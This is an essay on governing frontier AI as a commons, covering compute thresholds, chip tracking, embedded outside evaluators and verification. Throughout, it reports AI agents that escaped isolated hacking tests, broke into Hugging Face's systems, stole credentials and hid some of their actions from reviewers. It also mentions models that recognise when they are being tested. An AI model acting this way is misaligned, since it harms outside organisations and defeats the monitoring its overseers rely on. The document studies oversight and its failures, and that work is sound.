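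According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none. A warning that AI might become catastrophic at some unknown point could therefore lead developers to cooperate more, though probably not enough.

There are also reasons to expect developers to do better than the students, who played the real game once, anonymously, and had to choose without seeing what the others had bought. A larger potential loss also raises the dividing line, which is the player's loss divided by the net cost of a chip. If each student had stood to lose €150, the line would have been 158 chips, and even the range from 100 to 200, which is 100 chips wide, would have fallen below it.

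An AI catastrophe would cost a developer far more than €150, but slowing down would also be much more expensive than buying a chip. The calculation includes only the players' own losses, so if most of the harm falls on outsiders, the developers' share may be too small to keep them on the safe side of the line.

### What smaller incidents can teach

Developers can learn from incidents less serious than a catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to change its plans, and the company and two outside organisations published reports on it about six weeks later. A few incidents of this kind might persuade developers to adopt rules in time.

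However, the lessons may have to be precise. Lancaster University's *Uncertainty and cooperation in the fight against climate change* describes an experiment in which some groups received a warning that the threshold lay between $84 and $156, which removed 70 percent of the uncertainty. Others were told it lay between $108 and $132, which removed 90 percent. Groups given the narrower range cooperated significantly more than those given the wider one or those that remained uncertain. The researchers estimate that people need to know the threshold to within about 10 percent before a warning makes a meaningful difference.

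An AI incident doesn't supply a figure like that. The July attack showed that agents could break into another company's systems, but not how much more capable they would have to become before people could no longer stop them. Barrett and Dannenberg add that warnings can be false, fail to appear, or come when few options remain.

A small AI failure may also differ in kind from a large one. Overfishing causes both poor catches and the collapse of a fishery, so fishers who respond to poor catches are also working to prevent collapse. AI developers, however, are most likely to notice agents that break rules clumsily, and a fix that stops those agents may not work on a more capable system that hides what it is doing.

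OpenAI's experience between July and September supports both sides. The changes it made after the July attack did not prevent another agent from getting past its restrictions ten weeks later. But the September agent reached only an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India, and OpenAI stopped the training run. The company may now be better at catching such failures but still unable to prevent them.

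The speed of change is the more serious limit. Dietz, Ostrom and Stern observed in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons* that local institutions have sustained resources for centuries under stable conditions but often fail when change is rapid. At Törbel, 34 years passed between the founding of the association and the rule about winter feeding. Cows ate about as much grass at the end of that period as at the beginning, so what the villagers had learned still applied.

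OpenAI's models changed much more in seven months. In February 2026, the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" hacking ability, according to the model's system card. In September, it placed GPT-6 Astra in the next category, "Critical". Safeguards that were adequate for the first model may not be enough for the second, even if developers learned everything they could from the first one's mistakes.

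The institutions that have to respond to a new technology are often slower than the ones producing it. *Generic Lessons about Risks* notes that the organisations behind technological breakthroughs seem more innovative and flexible than those responsible for anticipating the hazards. A rule based on what a model can do would stay relevant for longer than one that names a particular model. It could also take effect before an accident, whereas a fishing village could usually wait for a bad season before changing its rules.

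## Can clear boundaries be drawn around frontier AI?

Ostrom's first principle calls for two boundaries, one around the resource and one around its users. The boundary around users seems to matter more, both in Cox's table and at Mawelle, where the fishers knew exactly where their beach was but could not keep out new nets.

The margin of safety in frontier AI has no physical boundary, so lawmakers have to decide which activities count as drawing on it and which companies should be responsible for them. So far, they have mostly used training compute to identify the activities and revenue to refine the choice of companies.

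### The lines in the law

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The main test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page (text as of 27 July 2026). Regulators presume that a model has these if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Companies may contest the presumption by showing that their model's capabilities don't amount to a systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

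California's SB 53 has a higher threshold and no such exceptions. The text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model) and reinforcement learning by the developer. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must publish basic information about new models and report serious incidents, but only large ones must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

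The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two boundaries, and so does Illinois' SB 315, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers in Illinois have until 2028 to publish their frameworks.

Here is how these lines apply to an imaginary company that sells its models in Europe and in all three states.

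| What the company does | EU presumption (10^25) | State "frontier developer" (10^26) | State "large frontier developer" (10^26 and $500 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and earns $200 million | Inside | Outside | Outside |
| Adds 6 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning to the model | Inside | Inside | Outside |
| Raises its revenue to $600 million | Inside | Inside | Inside from the following January |

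The model is the same in the last two rows, so the revenue threshold has little to do with how dangerous the model is. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing could train the largest model in the world without counting as a large developer, unless it belonged to a company with enough revenue. The threshold makes more sense as a way to match burdens to benefits, since companies that earn more from AI have more duties. New York also charges large developers for the cost of administering its law, much as Törbel's cattle owners owed work on the paths.

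Politics also helped decide where the lines were drawn. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee lists changes made to SB 53 "to address opposition concerns", including raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. New York's original RAISE Act had no revenue threshold for large developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that an amendment replaced the act's compute-based test with California's $500 million threshold.

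People outside AI companies disagree about whether any current model meets the compute threshold in California's SB 53. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says the law covers five to eight companies, but also that no current model meets the threshold, which it places several orders of magnitude above current training runs. In July 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring counted a handful of models above the threshold, and it is probably right. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* said in December 2024 that a handful of companies already had models that posed systemic risk. Most of these models presumably exceeded 10^25 FLOP, which is only one order of magnitude below California's threshold. Anyone in Törbel could count a neighbour's cows, but people outside an AI company have to estimate its training compute unless the company publishes the figure.

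### Clear lines and fitting lines

An advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can tell in advance when a model will cross it. According to recitals in the AI Act cited by the law firm Pinsent Masons, companies can be expected to know before they finish training that a model will exceed 10^25 FLOP, because training takes so much planning. SB 53 directs the officials who review its definitions to favour simple ones that developers can apply before training starts and outsiders can verify.

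It is much less certain that the line is in the right place. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which specify limits on training compute. The strictest would prohibit training starting at 10^24 FLOP, and the two loosest starting at 10^27, a thousand times higher. The strictest would ban models that the EU doesn't presume to be risky. Barrett and Dannenberg's students stopped cooperating even when their uncertainty about a threshold was less than 10 percent either way.

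There is therefore a trade-off between how clear a boundary is and how well it fits. A single number is clear, but it covers some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones. Judging each model by its capabilities would fit better, but a developer might not learn whether the rules apply until it had finished training. The EU's approach seems the better compromise, because the number settles most cases and either side can challenge it. This leaves some room to negotiate, as herders in the Sahel do.

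### Why chips are the best marker

A boundary based on compute works only if someone can find and count the compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the main case that this is possible. It compares compute with the other inputs to AI, and with the finished model, on four properties.

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Few suppliers |
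|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of chips in one place and a great deal of electricity. Sastry's team cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023.

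Chips are excludable because whoever has them can unplug them or refuse to let others use them. An algorithm is much harder to withhold once someone has published it. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

Chips are quantifiable because people can count them and look up how fast they run. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach the EU's compute threshold in 29 days and California's in about 290. An inspector who knows how many chips a company has can work out which thresholds it could cross, and how soon.

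Very few companies can make advanced chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced most of the world's advanced AI chips and depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML made. Nvidia designed more than 90 percent of the graphics processors in data centres.

The paper credits Ostrom's work on the commons as an inspiration for its emphasis on visibility and enforcement. It also describes compute as having the key attributes of a private good, which makes chips useful for drawing boundaries around frontier AI. Törbel's cows were also private property, and the village could limit them because each had an owner.

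The argument has held up fairly well since 2024. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, found that most of the world's AI computing power was still in relatively few large data centres and that a small number of factories still made virtually all high-end chips. New chips are easier to track than those already sold, and smuggled chips may leave no formal records.

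Barnett also warns that inspectors can keep track of a high share of chips while the number they miss grows dangerously large. Losing track of 1 percent of chips means 10,000 are missing if there are 1 million in total, but 200,000 if there are 20 million, which is twice the upper end of the range Barnett gives for training a frontier model. Verifying how people use the known chips is a separate problem.

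Chips are a much worse marker of who uses a model than of who trains it. Barnett gives a range of 10,000 to 100,000 graphics processors for training, but a few in a single cluster can run the trained model.

### What wears the boundary down

Suppose a village controls fishing in its bay by watching the harbour, because fishing there takes a trawler and only the harbour can hold one. Now suppose the cost of an equally effective boat falls by two-thirds every year. A boat that costs €900,000 today will cost about €33,000 in three years, and may be small enough to launch from any beach. The harbour guard will still count every trawler correctly, but more and more of the fishing will be done by boats that never use the harbour.

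Something like this is happening to AI because developers keep finding more efficient ways to train models. Barnett reports estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that needs 10^26 FLOP to train today would need less than 10^25 in a little over two years at the slowest rate, or in less than seven months at the fastest. That range is too wide to help a regulator decide when to revise a compute threshold, but even the slowest rate would make a fixed threshold obsolete within a few years.

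Developers can also avoid much of the cost through distillation, in which they train a small model on the outputs of someone else's larger one. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes how this lets the smaller model keep much of the larger one's performance. The New York State Senate's original act covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million, but the amended definitions contain no such clause.

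A company can also enter frontier AI by fine-tuning an existing model, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). SB 53 counts compute used for fine-tuning, but it defines a frontier developer by the compute that the developer itself has used or intends to use. A company that downloads a model and uses 10^24 FLOP to fine-tune it therefore appears to fall outside the definition, even if the fine-tuning removes the model's safeguards.

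Compute used after training escapes the lines completely. Many models give better answers when they spend longer working on a question, which is a form of inference, the computing that a model does in use. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing regimes and found that all of them impose duties on the basis of training compute and none on the basis of inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests measuring both with a weighted sum of their logarithms:

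score = *a* log(training compute) + *b* log(inference compute)

Suppose *a* is 1, *b* is 0.5 and the logarithms are to base 10. A model with 10^26 FLOP of training that uses 10^15 on a task scores 26 + 7.5 = 33.5. A model with a tenth of the training scores the same if it uses a hundred times as much compute on the task (25 + 8.5). The paper calls this measure imperfect, and it would be awkward to put into law, because customers may decide how long to run a model months after the developer has trained it. This difficulty would matter less if, as Barnett suggests, the most dangerous amounts of inference are possible only on large clusters that governments could already watch.

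Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, may weaken the boundary most. Edwards and Emberson of the research institute Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that these models were about four months behind closed ones. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Legal boundaries may still include whoever trained the model, but they exclude the people who download it. Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that, under New York's law, companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers.

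A four-month lag in general capability means that the leaders can't count on keeping a skill to themselves for long, though some dangerous skills may take longer to spread because they depend on unpublished data or on running the model at great expense. The fishers at Mawelle at least knew how many nets there were, because new ones had to use the same beach.

### Is it enough to cover the leaders?

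New dangers should usually appear first in the most capable models, so rules for the few companies that build them could give everyone else some warning. A small group is also easier to govern than the thousands of companies that merely use AI. SB 53 is based partly on this reasoning. It is meant to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, though its findings state that those companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that new laws may then be necessary.

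Over time, a fixed compute threshold will cover more than the leading models. Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Lawmakers would have to raise the threshold to keep covering only the most advanced models. Barnett argues instead that a threshold meant to stop anyone from training a dangerous model has to fall as training becomes more efficient.

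For example, suppose the largest training run uses 10^27 FLOP today, this figure quadruples every year, and regulators always set the threshold at a tenth of it. Suppose also that training a model to have a dangerous skill takes 10^26 FLOP today, and that efficiency improves at the slowest rate in Barnett's range.

| Years from now | Line that follows the leaders | Compute needed for the dangerous skill | How many times lower |
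|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 12 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 144 |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,728 |

A boundary that moves with the leading models is therefore enough only if a skill stops being dangerous by the time models with that skill become cheap. This sometimes happens. For example, if only a few companies have the first models that can find a certain kind of software flaw, they can help others fix it before criminals have similar models. The European Commission made a similar point when it wrote that the set of systemic-risk models may change as society adapts. But society can't patch the human body against a new virus in the same way, and four months is a short time even for fixing software. Such a boundary is useful mainly for early warning and can't protect the margin of safety by itself.

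### What it would take to move the line

Someone needs the authority to move the line in either direction. In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents this as a model because it doesn't need the full approval of Parliament. In the United States, a federal executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models left the definition to the director of the National Security Agency.

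The states have slower procedures. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but the legislature has to act on them. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power. New York's first report with recommended updates is due in 2028. In Illinois, the engrossed bill (the version one chamber passed to the other) sets the first report for January 2029, two and a half years after the governor signed the law. Even at the slowest rate in Barnett's range, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about sixteenfold in those two and a half years.

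Annual reviews are also slow compared with the progress of open-weight models. If the four-month lag holds, open models will match today's best closed ones in four months and have another eight to improve before the next review.

Törbel's winter-feeding rule avoided this problem because the limit on cows fell automatically after a bad harvest. Lawmakers could copy this by defining the threshold as a fraction of the largest training run that developers report. Developers would need to know the threshold before they started training, and the regulator would need honest reports from all of them, including those abroad. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who has called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". A self-adjusting threshold would answer part of that criticism, but it would move only after a leading developer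 reported a larger training run.

Covering dangerous models that take less compute to train requires a second threshold, based on capabilities, that stays fixed when the compute threshold rises. The EU's power to designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk comes closest to this. Using that power well would require testing many models that nobody presumes to be dangerous, and testing them before release if the developer plans to publish the weights. Designating an open-weight model after release can impose new duties on its developer, but it can't recall copies that others have already downloaded.

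## Who can monitor frontier developers, and to whom do the monitors answer?

A threshold restrains developers only if someone checks how much compute they use and what their models can do. Under Ostrom's fourth principle, the monitors would be the resource's users themselves or people who answer to them.

### Why watching was cheap on a canal

On the irrigation canals Ostrom studied, monitoring each other took farmers no extra time, because the next farmer was already waiting at the gate. It also revealed nothing valuable, because seeing when a neighbour closes a gate doesn't teach a farmer how to grow better crops.

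Frontier developers can't see their rivals' training runs, and the rivals have good reason to keep them private. Evidence that a model is safe often includes details of how the company built it. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents, encountered this problem when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up other developers.

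Rivals could inspect one another, as nuclear power companies do, only if they found a way to protect such secrets. The obvious way is to have a go-between examine all the evidence and tell the developers what it means. Each developer would then rely on the go-between's word when deciding whether to hold back, unlike the farmer at the gate, who can see for themselves.

The go-between would also have to work for the public, because rivals who watch one another only for their own sake may overlook harm to outsiders. This is why Stern wanted monitors to be independent of the main users and to answer to everyone affected.

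### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face

A developer's own staff have the best view of its models because they can read the logs, the agents' transcripts and every test result. But staff can still miss a lot, as happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traced the attack to a test of hacking skills in which OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. The dates below for Hugging Face's side come from the company's report, which Dubach summarised in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The dates for OpenAI's discovery come from a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison.

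| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July | OpenAI's agents start sending each other messages through a software repository on the company's own systems |
| 9 July | They take the first action that Hugging Face could later recover |
| 11 July | They enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
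| 19 July | OpenAI identifies an attack on its own repository and links it to the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, hears that it already has, and realises that its agents were behind the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. It ended the attack two days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. The company went public three days after that, still not knowing who had sent the agents.

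OpenAI found out what had happened only twelve days after the agents' first message and nine days after they entered Hugging Face's production systems. It then disclosed the incident promptly, publishing its first account the next day (OpenAI, 2026). In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI wrote that it had detected the unexpected behaviour and investigated it, but according to Willison's dates, it identified the attack on its repository three days after Hugging Face's announcement. The agents had left more than 70,000 messages and files there, on a system that OpenAI ran and could have searched at any time.

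The victim therefore acted as the monitor, like the next farmer in an irrigation rotation, who notices when water is missing. Victims have a strong reason to watch, and no developer can edit what they find. But they see only what reaches them, and most are less able to investigate than Hugging Face. A hospital or a town council might not have noticed the intrusion, which Hugging Face detected and analysed largely with its own AI, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

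A legal deadline for reporting would probably not have helped. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, counted from when they discover it, so a company that monitors its agents carelessly gets more time than one that monitors them well.

Anthropic may have taken longer to disclose its breaches. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts that Anthropic's models reached the open internet from tests that were supposed to be sealed off, then got into the systems of outside organisations. The Anadolu Agency reported on Anthropic's disclosure in July 2026 and dated the faulty tests back to April, so the public may have heard about the earliest breach about three months after it happened.

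ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attack on Hugging Face led to a wave of similar admissions, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". He still has to prove this, but a court can order OpenAI to hand over internal records, which no outside evaluator can do.

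### Six days inside OpenAI

After the attack, OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to study what its agents had done. They first had two days on the premises, but when they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI gave them more data and invited them back twice, for a total of six days. Their report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's was 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

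OpenAI decided which questions the outside investigators could examine. They could look at the agents' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July, but not at earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's response. They could therefore explain in detail how the agents had worked together, but not why OpenAI took so long to notice.

The reviewers had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Some of the evidence was also false, because agents had successfully disguised some of their own actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. Canal guards don't face this problem, since the water they monitor can't alter the record of where it went.

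OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the investigators' private report to the company. Wijk and colleagues stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also openly acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions.

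METR's need for an invitation from the developer seems a more serious weakness than its free credits, because it could have bought the credits but can't buy an invitation. The official at Törbel gained by finding offences because he kept half the fines, whereas even an honest evaluator has some reason to go easy on a developer if it needs that developer's permission to return.

Visits after an accident also come too late to prevent it. Earlier in the year, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers had given METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed that exercise to be repeated at intervals. But most outside testing took place shortly before a company released a finished model.

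Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that external testing before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally for months before release, and the danger depends partly on how well it monitors that use. Models that recognise when someone is testing them also make evaluations less informative. Apollo Research hopes to do embedded work itself, so it has an interest in concluding that embedded evaluators are necessary. The attack supports that conclusion, though, because one of the two models involved was for internal research only, and no test before a public release would have covered it.

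### Have the companies kept their September pledges?

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company with employee-like access. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Both companies then sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, according to a Reuters report described in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

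Anthropic began to carry out its pledge a month later, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had started work. Under the terms NDTV reports, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require "narrowly defined" redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what was redacted.

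The first results came out three weeks later. Anthropic had published a report on the risks of its models in August, and METR checked the part about AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's public disagreement with its host on this point shows that it has some real independence.

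Broad redactions in METR's assessment of research speed left the published evidence much thinner than the evidence METR saw. METR was able to list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know how much is missing, but they have to take METR's word for what the missing evidence means.

OpenAI took two months to sign agreements with its evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations. The terms in this table come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and from the organisations' and OpenAI's announcements as reported in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

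| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff it may speak to and can withhold information, for example to protect trade secrets |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |
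| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | The work covers less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

These agreements don't yet fulfil Altman's promise. Transluce described its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, looking at a handful of models and selected tests. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible evaluators but concluded that it had fallen short of the pledge. OpenAI instead linked the programme to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of late September that calls for independent assessment but, in Mowshowitz's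 view, commits the company to less than the pledge does.

The programme could still become what Altman promised. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment after the pilot, in early 2027, and Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI refused. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each evaluator and makes the final decision on much of what they examine. Mother Jones's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so the magazine is not neutral, but the published terms support its objection.

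### Can employees speak to the monitors?

A village guard can learn a lot by talking to the farmers, and an evaluator can likewise learn from an AI company's employees, who know about shortcuts that may never appear in a log. How much the evaluator can find out therefore depends partly on whether employees can speak freely.

Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI's staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that someone switched off a monitoring system for a weekend. Apollo would have to find proof in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours, but it also discourages engineers from speaking up when OpenAI might identify them from the request for confirmation.

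Employees may risk their jobs by talking to outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported in October that OpenAI had fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the firings, evaluators can't learn much from employees who are afraid. METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would address part of the problem.

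### Who pays, and who sees the full report?

METR has gone further than most evaluators to avoid depending on developers for money. It lists foundations, individual donors and Britain's AI Security Institute among its supporters, and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. The free credits it used at OpenAI were worth less than 1 percent of that.

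Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide. Several evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a laboratory with which they do other significant business. Anthropic itself says an evaluator shouldn't depend financially on the company it evaluates. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but the managers running the partnership may still want to keep a valuable client happy.

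Goodfire's position is also awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and he compares Goodfire's planned work at OpenAI to a contractor's. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

The table compares the main monitors, including public bodies.

| Monitor | Who pays | Access | What it may publish | Whom it answers to |
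|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's own safety staff | The developer | The fullest | What the company approves | Managers and the board |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Its findings, after redactions | Its own board |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce, with free compute from OpenAI | A few models, and selected tests and records | Findings on released models, after redactions | Its own board |
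| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | More limited than METR's | Less than METR | Its own management, with Anthropic as its client |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | Models that developers agree to share | Its findings, within those agreements | Government ministers |
| The European AI Office | Taxpayers | Documents and information it can demand by law | Findings that don't reveal trade secrets | The European Commission |

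Developers hired or invited the monitors with the best access. Monitors that answer to a public authority mostly have less access, and Britain's institute also depends on the companies' consent. No monitor in the table has both the access METR has and the power to require it.

The European Union comes closest to having such a power. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and information from companies that supply general-purpose models, and can test the models itself if those aren't enough. It still needs people who know what to ask for, which is one reason for METR's contract with the AI Office. Illinois will require audits of large developers from 2028, but if a company chooses and pays its auditor, the audit may have the same weakness as Accenture's work for Anthropic.

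The rules on who sees the full findings matter as much as the rules on access. Transluce will give its complete report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees safety at the company. That is better than giving it only to the managers whose work Transluce is assessing. But people outside OpenAI, who would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe, will get an edited version. A regulator could receive the full report and keep its trade secrets from competitors, which would bring the arrangement closer to Stern's idea.

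More evaluators would not necessarily help. In Cox's table, the presence of accountable monitors distinguished successes from failures much better than the presence of monitors of any kind. OpenAI's four evaluators can study more than one could, but all four depend on OpenAI for access.

### Checks between rival states

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, neither would accept the other's word or that of an evaluator from the other country. They would have to rely on evidence that foreign inspectors can check.

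Chips are the easiest to count. Each government could declare how many it has and where they are, and inspectors could check that a random sample of them is there. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 1,000 of them. If inspectors pick 300 from the list, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. But a sample from the declared list can't reveal chips that the country never declared. To find those, inspectors would need factory sales records and a way to trace smuggled chips.

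Inspectors could work out how much computing a data centre can do by visiting it and measuring its electricity use, but they could not tell from this alone what the computing was for, because the same chips can train a frontier model or answer customers' questions.

Inspectors would have to check the computation itself. Each chip could record a digital fingerprint of the model weights in its memory at random moments. The developer would later hand over a record of its training run, and inspectors would repeat a few randomly chosen pieces to see whether they produced the same fingerprints. If the run has 1,000 equal pieces, repeating 20 takes 2 percent of the original compute. If the developer faked 100 pieces to hide other work, inspectors would have about an 88 percent chance of choosing at least one of them. If it faked only one, the chance would be 2 percent. The method is therefore better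 at exposing a large secret project than a small one.

It also has practical problems. Computers with thousands of chips don't always produce the same result twice, so inspectors would have to allow for small differences without leaving room for cheating. They would also need the training data and the design of the model. Anthropic withholds the design even from METR, which works in its offices and doesn't sell models, and it would be much less willing to share it with a rival government. Both sides would need sealed equipment that could repeat the work and reveal only whether the results matched, and each would have to believe that the other had not tampered with the equipment.

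Chip counts are probably the closest to being usable, because most of the chips are still in the few large data centres that Barnett described. Checks on how people use the chips seem much further off, because the experience of METR and OpenAI's other evaluators suggests that even a friendly evaluator in the same country has to negotiate over what it can see.

These checks would also have missed the attack on Hugging Face. The chips were running a test that OpenAI had started, so an inspector who counted them or asked what they were for would have found nothing wrong. To notice the attack, the inspector would have had to read the agents' messages to one another, which OpenAI's own staff had not done in time.

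## Can penalties for AI developers be graduated as they are in lasting commons?

The irrigation district at Castellón usually fined violators a few pennies. It could be lenient because it could survive a stolen turn of water, but an AI developer's first serious violation might do irreparable damage.

### Why start small?

Cox and colleagues explain that graduated penalties keep a community together while still punishing serious cases. Such penalties are also proportionate to the offence, much as the second principle keeps burdens proportionate to benefits.

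Counting offences also helps to separate mistakes from cheating. An honest company might break a reporting rule by accident in one year out of ten, while a dishonest one breaks it every year and has a 50 percent chance of getting caught each time. If all the honest company's accidents come to light, after ten years it would have one recorded offence on average, and the dishonest company would have five.

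| Chance of having on record | Honest company | Dishonest company |
|---|---|---|
| At least one offence | 65 percent | 99.9 percent |
| At least three offences | 7 percent | 95 percent |

A crushing penalty for the first offence would hit about two-thirds of honest companies. Reserved for the third offence, the penalty would hit only 7 percent of them and still reach nearly all the dishonest ones, but a dishonest company would take six years on average to reach its third recorded offence.

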